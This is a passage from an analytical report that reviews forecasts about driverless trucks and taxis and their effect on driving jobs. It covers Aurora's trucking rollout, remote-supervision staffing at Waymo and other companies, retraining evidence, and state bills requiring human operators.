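Leonard and colleagues were less skeptical about platooning, the scenario they chose for trucks. They expected increasingly automated convoys to expand along long-haul routes, and Viscelli had thought companies might adopt the simplest version by the end of 2018. But the truck maker Daimler stopped developing platooning in January 2019, a year and a half before the brief, because the fuel savings were disappointing. Peloton Technology, the leading American developer, later closed, and Aurora skipped platooning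 and went straight to trucks that drive alone.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora's first driverless route ran between Dallas and Houston. By October 2025 the company had passed 100,000 driverless miles and opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). At an average of 50 mph, that trip takes 12 hours, an hour longer than federal rules allow one person to drive in a shift.

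Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's driverless total passed 250,000 miles in January 2026. Paxton gives 440,000 miles by June but does not say that all of them were driverless. Waymo's taxis drove about 75 times as far in California alone in the third quarter of 2026.

Aurora had only five trucks operating in October 2025 and hoped to have ten by the end of that year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

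Aurora's service has stayed in the part of the country that the brief would lead one to expect. By early 2026 it covered ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona and could run at night and in fog, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. Aurora had to postpone its validation for rain and strong wind to January 2026, according to TipRanks' *aurora innovations earnings call progress amid challenges* (2025). The service is close to Mohan and Vaishnav's southern case, which affects about a tenth of long-haul hours.

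For much of this time the trucks also carried an observer. Soon after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put one in the driver's seat. The observer was not there to drive, so these trips still count as driverless, but a company that has to pay someone to sit in the cab saves little on labor. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised that its second-generation trucks, built on a different manufacturer's vehicle, would run without an observer.

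Those trucks went into service in July 2026, and Aurora plans to operate on a far larger scale than it has so far. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) said it was ready to put "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year." Its specific target is more than 200 by the end of December. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to the trucks, aims to be equipping them at a rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

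Aurora had revenue of only $2 million in the second quarter and a net loss of $270 million, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 中财网. The report says Aurora expected 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, ten times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Paxton writes that the carrier Hirschbach agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped vehicles, but the Chinese report calls the deal a memorandum of understanding, with the trucks due to join Hirschbach's fleet in 2027 and 2028.

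Aurora still forecast rapid growth in October. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that month that the company expected 2027 revenue to rise 150 percent from its late-2026 level. By then, Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas.

These developments broadly follow Viscelli's timetable, but late. He thought a few trucking companies might start running automated trucks between transfer yards on Interstate 10 in the Southwest three to seven years after his report, so by 2025. Aurora's route to El Paso opened in October 2025. His next stage, with several thousand automated trucks on the road by 2028, would require much faster growth than Aurora has achieved so far.

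### The effect on truckers so far

Nobody appears to have measured an effect of driverless trucks on truckers' jobs or pay, and there have been too few of these trucks for one to show up in national figures. If each truck does the highway work of two drivers, as Viscelli thought possible, 200 trucks could replace at most about 400 drivers. By comparison, the country gained 276,300 heavy-truck drivers between 2018 and 2024, nearly the number of jobs Viscelli considered at risk.

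On the same assumption, removing 11,800 jobs a year would take about 5,900 new driverless trucks annually, roughly six times the production rate Roush hopes to reach by the end of 2026. American companies bought about 250,000 heavy trucks in 2016, so manufacturers could build 5,900 driverless ones a year if carriers wanted them.

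## New jobs and the policies proposed for drivers and public transit

Leonard and colleagues were confident that driverless vehicles would create jobs as well as eliminate them. By late 2026, many of the expected jobs existed. Company disclosures show that one of them, remote supervision, can make up for only a small fraction of the driving jobs that could be lost.

### The jobs the authors expected

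| Role | Work | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watches an automated vehicle during testing and takes over if it fails | Driving and constant attention |
| Remote supervisor or dispatcher | Monitors vehicles from a control room and helps them when they are stuck | Working with the automation; strong language skills |
| Customer service agent | Helps passengers | Call-center skills |
| Field technician or mechanic | Recovers, repairs and maintains vehicles | Technical training for more complex vehicles |
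| Engineer | Develops the system and makes the case that it is safe | Advanced technical training |

The authors admitted that the skills for remote and fleet jobs were still largely unknown. They warned that driving a vehicle from a remote center might be "a step down in job quality" for many professional drivers. Engineering jobs would be good, but the training required would put them out of reach for many.

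Safety driving is the easiest job for professional drivers to move into, and the authors recommended it as a way into the autonomous vehicle industry. But the job is temporary wherever testing succeeds, because the purpose of testing is to make safety drivers unnecessary.

### How many vehicles one person can oversee

Remote supervision could last longer, but the number of jobs depends on how many vehicles each worker oversees. If each worker oversees N vehicles, each vehicle on the road supports 1/N of a job, and its remote labor cost is 1/N of a worker's hourly cost. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles and workers who cost $30 an hour.

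| Vehicles per worker (N) | Workers on duty | Remote labor cost per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $30.00 |
| 5 | 200 | $6.00 |
| 20 | 50 | $1.50 |
| 40 | 25 | $0.75 |

Raising N, the number of vehicles each remote worker supervises, makes the service cheaper and removes jobs in the same proportion. For remote supervision to employ as many people as driving did, the fleet would have to become N times as large. Most of the savings come at low values of N. Going from 20 vehicles per worker to 40 saves only 75 cents an hour per vehicle but halves the remaining jobs. A legal limit on N might therefore cost companies little, but it would not protect many jobs either.

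In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per agent was lower because some vehicles are always parked. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers, before allowing for leave and training. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or over 1,300 for each of those jobs, which is far more than a taxi driver could give.

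Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential. All seven companies investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo did tell Markey that requests per mile were falling and that its staffing would change accordingly. If that trend continues, N will keep rising.

### Remote work as a job

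About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, so by the same calculation roughly 150 full-time jobs are in the United States. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected mainly on grounds of safety and security, noting that overseas agents need a local driver's license but not an American one. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) also asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. If Congress required companies to move these jobs to the United States, employment there would rise only slightly at Waymo's current size.

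The MIT brief suggested remote driving as a path for displaced drivers, but most of this work consists of answering queries from the vehicle or suggesting routes, which the software can accept or reject. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort. Driving experience is therefore less useful for these jobs than the brief assumed.

Some companies still value driving experience. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora has retrained some of its own commercially licensed drivers as remote specialists. They work 12-hour day or night shifts in Texas or Pittsburgh, three or four days a week, and are eligible for bonuses, company stock and benefits. That could be an improvement for a trucker used to weeks away from home. In the other companies' letters to Markey, Tesla said it tries to hire people with ride-hailing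 or similar experience, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, strongly prefers a relevant bachelor's degree. Waymo judges its agents on accuracy and speed and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake.

None of the letters includes a wage, so it is impossible to tell whether the authors were right to fear lower pay, though the strict monitoring at Waymo does resemble call-center work.

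### Work at the depot and on the street

Waymo told Markey that it has few remote staff compared with the mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and others who support its fleet, many of whom work for partner companies. It said this support work provides hundreds of job opportunities in the cities it serves, but gave no precise count. These jobs could grow more steadily than remote ones because every additional car needs charging and cleaning, no matter how well it drives.

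The brief doesn't include cleaning in its list of new roles and discusses it only as an added cost during the pandemic, but cleaning has turned out to be one of the more accessible jobs. In *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, Landymore (2026) reports that former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Reist's (2026) interview with a depot worker, *Cleaning Up Poop*, shows how unpleasant the work can be.

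Autonomous vehicles also create gig work. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a Waymo, and people on a towing app have earned as much as $24 for closing one, according to Fortune (2026). Finding the car can take them up to an hour. This work could hardly replace a driver's full-time income.

### What the authors recommended

Leonard and colleagues made five main recommendations:

- **Infrastructure:** Governments should invest in roads, public transit and communications, partly through partnerships with companies, without letting the public side carry a disproportionate share of the risk.
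- **Training:** Community colleges should offer flexible programs for autonomy-related jobs, and continued public investment should help drivers move into fields such as software, robotics, testing and vehicle electrification.
- **Research:** The federal government should spend more on basic research into perception, prediction and planning, artificial intelligence, and how people and machines work together.
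- **Safety and access:** The country should aim to cut traffic deaths and injuries "by several orders of magnitude" over the coming decades, while ensuring access for elderly and disabled passengers.
- **Dialogue:** Officials should involve local communities in decisions about deployment, and technology developers and workers should discuss what skills the new jobs need.

The recommendations have no budgets or deadlines, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out. The safety goal is far more ambitious than it sounds. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, and cutting them by two orders of magnitude would leave 400, while cutting them by three would leave 40. The authors probably meant a very large reduction.

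### Buses, shuttles and public transit

The brief presents public transit as a promising use for automation. Early driverless vehicles are limited to mapped areas, which suits buses because their routes are fixed. Many buses also have their own lanes and signals, which simplify the driving. Bus passengers are used to sharing a vehicle, which taxi passengers dislike, so cheaper bus travel would add less traffic than cheaper taxi rides.

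The brief also describes small driverless shuttles as feeders that could connect stations with places existing routes don't reach. This would take far less time and money than building a new rail line. Its example is May Mobility, whose electric shuttles linked transport hubs with nearby commercial developments. By March 2026 the company had carried out more than 20 deployments, but its remote team was still small and worked mostly during the day.

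Whether shuttles feed transit or compete with it depends heavily on the price of driving. The brief cites a simulation by Sergey Naumov, David Keith and Charles Fine, who concluded that automated vehicles and shared rides would speed up the shift to sustainable transport only if policies also made driving less attractive. The brief lists road pricing, congestion charges and taxes on nearly empty vehicles as options but takes no position on them. This is the weakest part of its case for transit, because it cites evidence that such policies matter.

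The brief rated the threat to the country's 680,000 bus drivers as low for at least a decade, since Level 4 automation would take that long to spread. That is hard to reconcile with its point that fixed routes suit automation. A better reason to consider the threat low may be that a bus, like an airliner, spreads its driver's wages over many passengers. Bus drivers could still lose work indirectly if driverless taxis draw away passengers and transit agencies cut routes in response. The brief also predicted that automated taxis would keep challenging transit systems and their employees.

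Illinois lawmakers could revisit a bill to test self-driving vehicles and study their role in public transit, according to *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public transit* (Malevska, 2026).

### Retraining or a stronger safety net

The brief relies mostly on training, which makes sense if change is slow. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) started from the opposite assumption, a rapid transition that eliminated more than 4 million driving jobs. It called for:

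- unemployment benefits that start automatically for eligible workers and last longer when unemployment is high
- a "progressive basic income," paid through an expanded Social Security system
- subsidized education and fully funded job centers
- automatic Medicaid coverage for displaced workers with low incomes
- support for those who want to start a business.

The case for this is that many drivers would have trouble finding another job as good. About 93 percent of drivers had no bachelor's degree. Driving jobs paid less than other work overall, but they paid the typical Hispanic worker over $5,800 a year more than other jobs did, and the typical Black worker nearly $2,500 more.

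The forecast of 4 million lost jobs looks far too pessimistic so far, but that does not undermine the whole plan. Automatic unemployment benefits cost little extra if the layoffs never come, so they are useful insurance even if the brief's slower timetable is right. A basic income is harder to justify because the government would pay it whether or not the layoffs came. Unemployment benefits normally exclude the self-employed, however, and most ride-hailing drivers work as independent contractors.

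Evidence on retraining is mixed. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) studied displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year of community college raised men's long-term earnings by about 9 percent and women's by about 13 percent. Technical, math and science courses brought larger gains, while other courses brought little or nothing. But a randomized evaluation of federal programs that Mathematica completed in 2017 found that offering job seekers funded training did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months.

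This gives some support to the brief's emphasis on technical courses. Aurora is backing one such program in Dallas, an apprenticeship in diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair. But older truckers have fewer years to recover the cost of going back to school, and courses can't help much if there are too few jobs for the people who finish them.

### Requiring a human on board

Unions have focused on keeping human drivers in vehicles. A Teamsters spokesperson promised to block any "dangerous" bill that does not both require a human operator and let communities set their own rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Supporters say these requirements protect jobs and the public. California assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who sponsored a bill requiring a human operator, denied that it banned the technology, since companies could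 test and deploy their trucks with a human on board. She accused the industry of wanting "a ban on humans in trucks," according to Land Line's *Rules on autonomous trucks a trending topic at statehouses*.

The industry replies that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers. Jeff Farrah, who heads its trade association, said in 2023 that a human-operator rule would preserve a status quo in which 4,400 people had died on California's roads in a year, Transport Topics reported. That figure covers all motor vehicle crashes, most of which don't involve heavy trucks. Opponents of the bill pointed out that driverless trucks had never had a fatal crash, but human-driven trucks typically go tens of millions of miles between fatal crashes, far more than driverless ones had covered. Waymo has much stronger safety evidence, but it comes from cars, not 80,000-pound trucks. Over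 their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

Requiring a human on board every truck keeps N at 1 in the earlier illustration. The rule protects jobs by giving up nearly all the savings on labor, so a state that adopts it is likely to get few driverless trucks. The industry is right that this amounts to a ban in practice, but a state could still help drivers in other ways without the rule.

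### What governments have done

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) and AB 2286 (2024) | Require a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both |
| California vehicle regulations | Allow driverless trucks over 10,001 pounds, with permits | Final on April 28, 2026; Teamsters sued in August |
| Colorado HB 26-1286 | Effectively ban driverless commercial trucks | Before lawmakers in March 2026 |
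| Minnesota HF3810/SF4014 | Require a licensed operator in the driver's seat | In committee in spring 2026 |
| Minnesota HF4216/SF4381 | Block autonomous trucks until an advisory board studies them, and still require an operator afterwards | In committee in spring 2026 |
| Iowa human-driver bills | Restrict commercial self-driving vehicles and make owners liable for crashes | Advanced from House subcommittees in February 2026 |

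Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* opposes the bill and notes that no state had yet passed such a ban, while about three dozen had explicitly authorized testing or deployment. The details of the Minnesota bills come from Land Line, and those of the Iowa bills from Hanson's (2026) *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*.

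Unions have had more success in stopping bills that would help the industry. Such bills had stalled in at least eight states by May 2026, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, vetoed a 2023 bill that would have let truck platoons run with a driver only in the lead truck, the arrangement that Viscelli preferred.

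The California lawsuit is partly about job losses. According to the Teamsters (2026), the state used a shortened process for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year, and estimated that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs. The estimate may be right for that year, because companies must start by testing with safety drivers, as NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026) explains. But a one-year estimate would miss nearly all the job losses that worry drivers. The union wants the court to rescind the rules. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the lawsuit obstructionist and a break with the union's history of adapting to new technology.

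Congress had not passed legislation on driverless vehicles by May 2026, despite the Trump administration's support for the industry. In August, states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks without federal regulations (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In October, the Department of Transportation set out a path from limited deployments to broader ones (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). Its national freight plan also lists a "capable workforce" among six goals, though listing the goal does not itself fund training (Venable, 2026, *The On-Ramp*).

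Most of this political effort has gone into deciding whether a truck needs a driver. The training the brief recommended and the income support the Center for Global Policy Solutions wanted have played little part in the dispute. Drivers who lose work can still use general programs such as the federally funded American Job Centers, which serve displaced workers from any industry.
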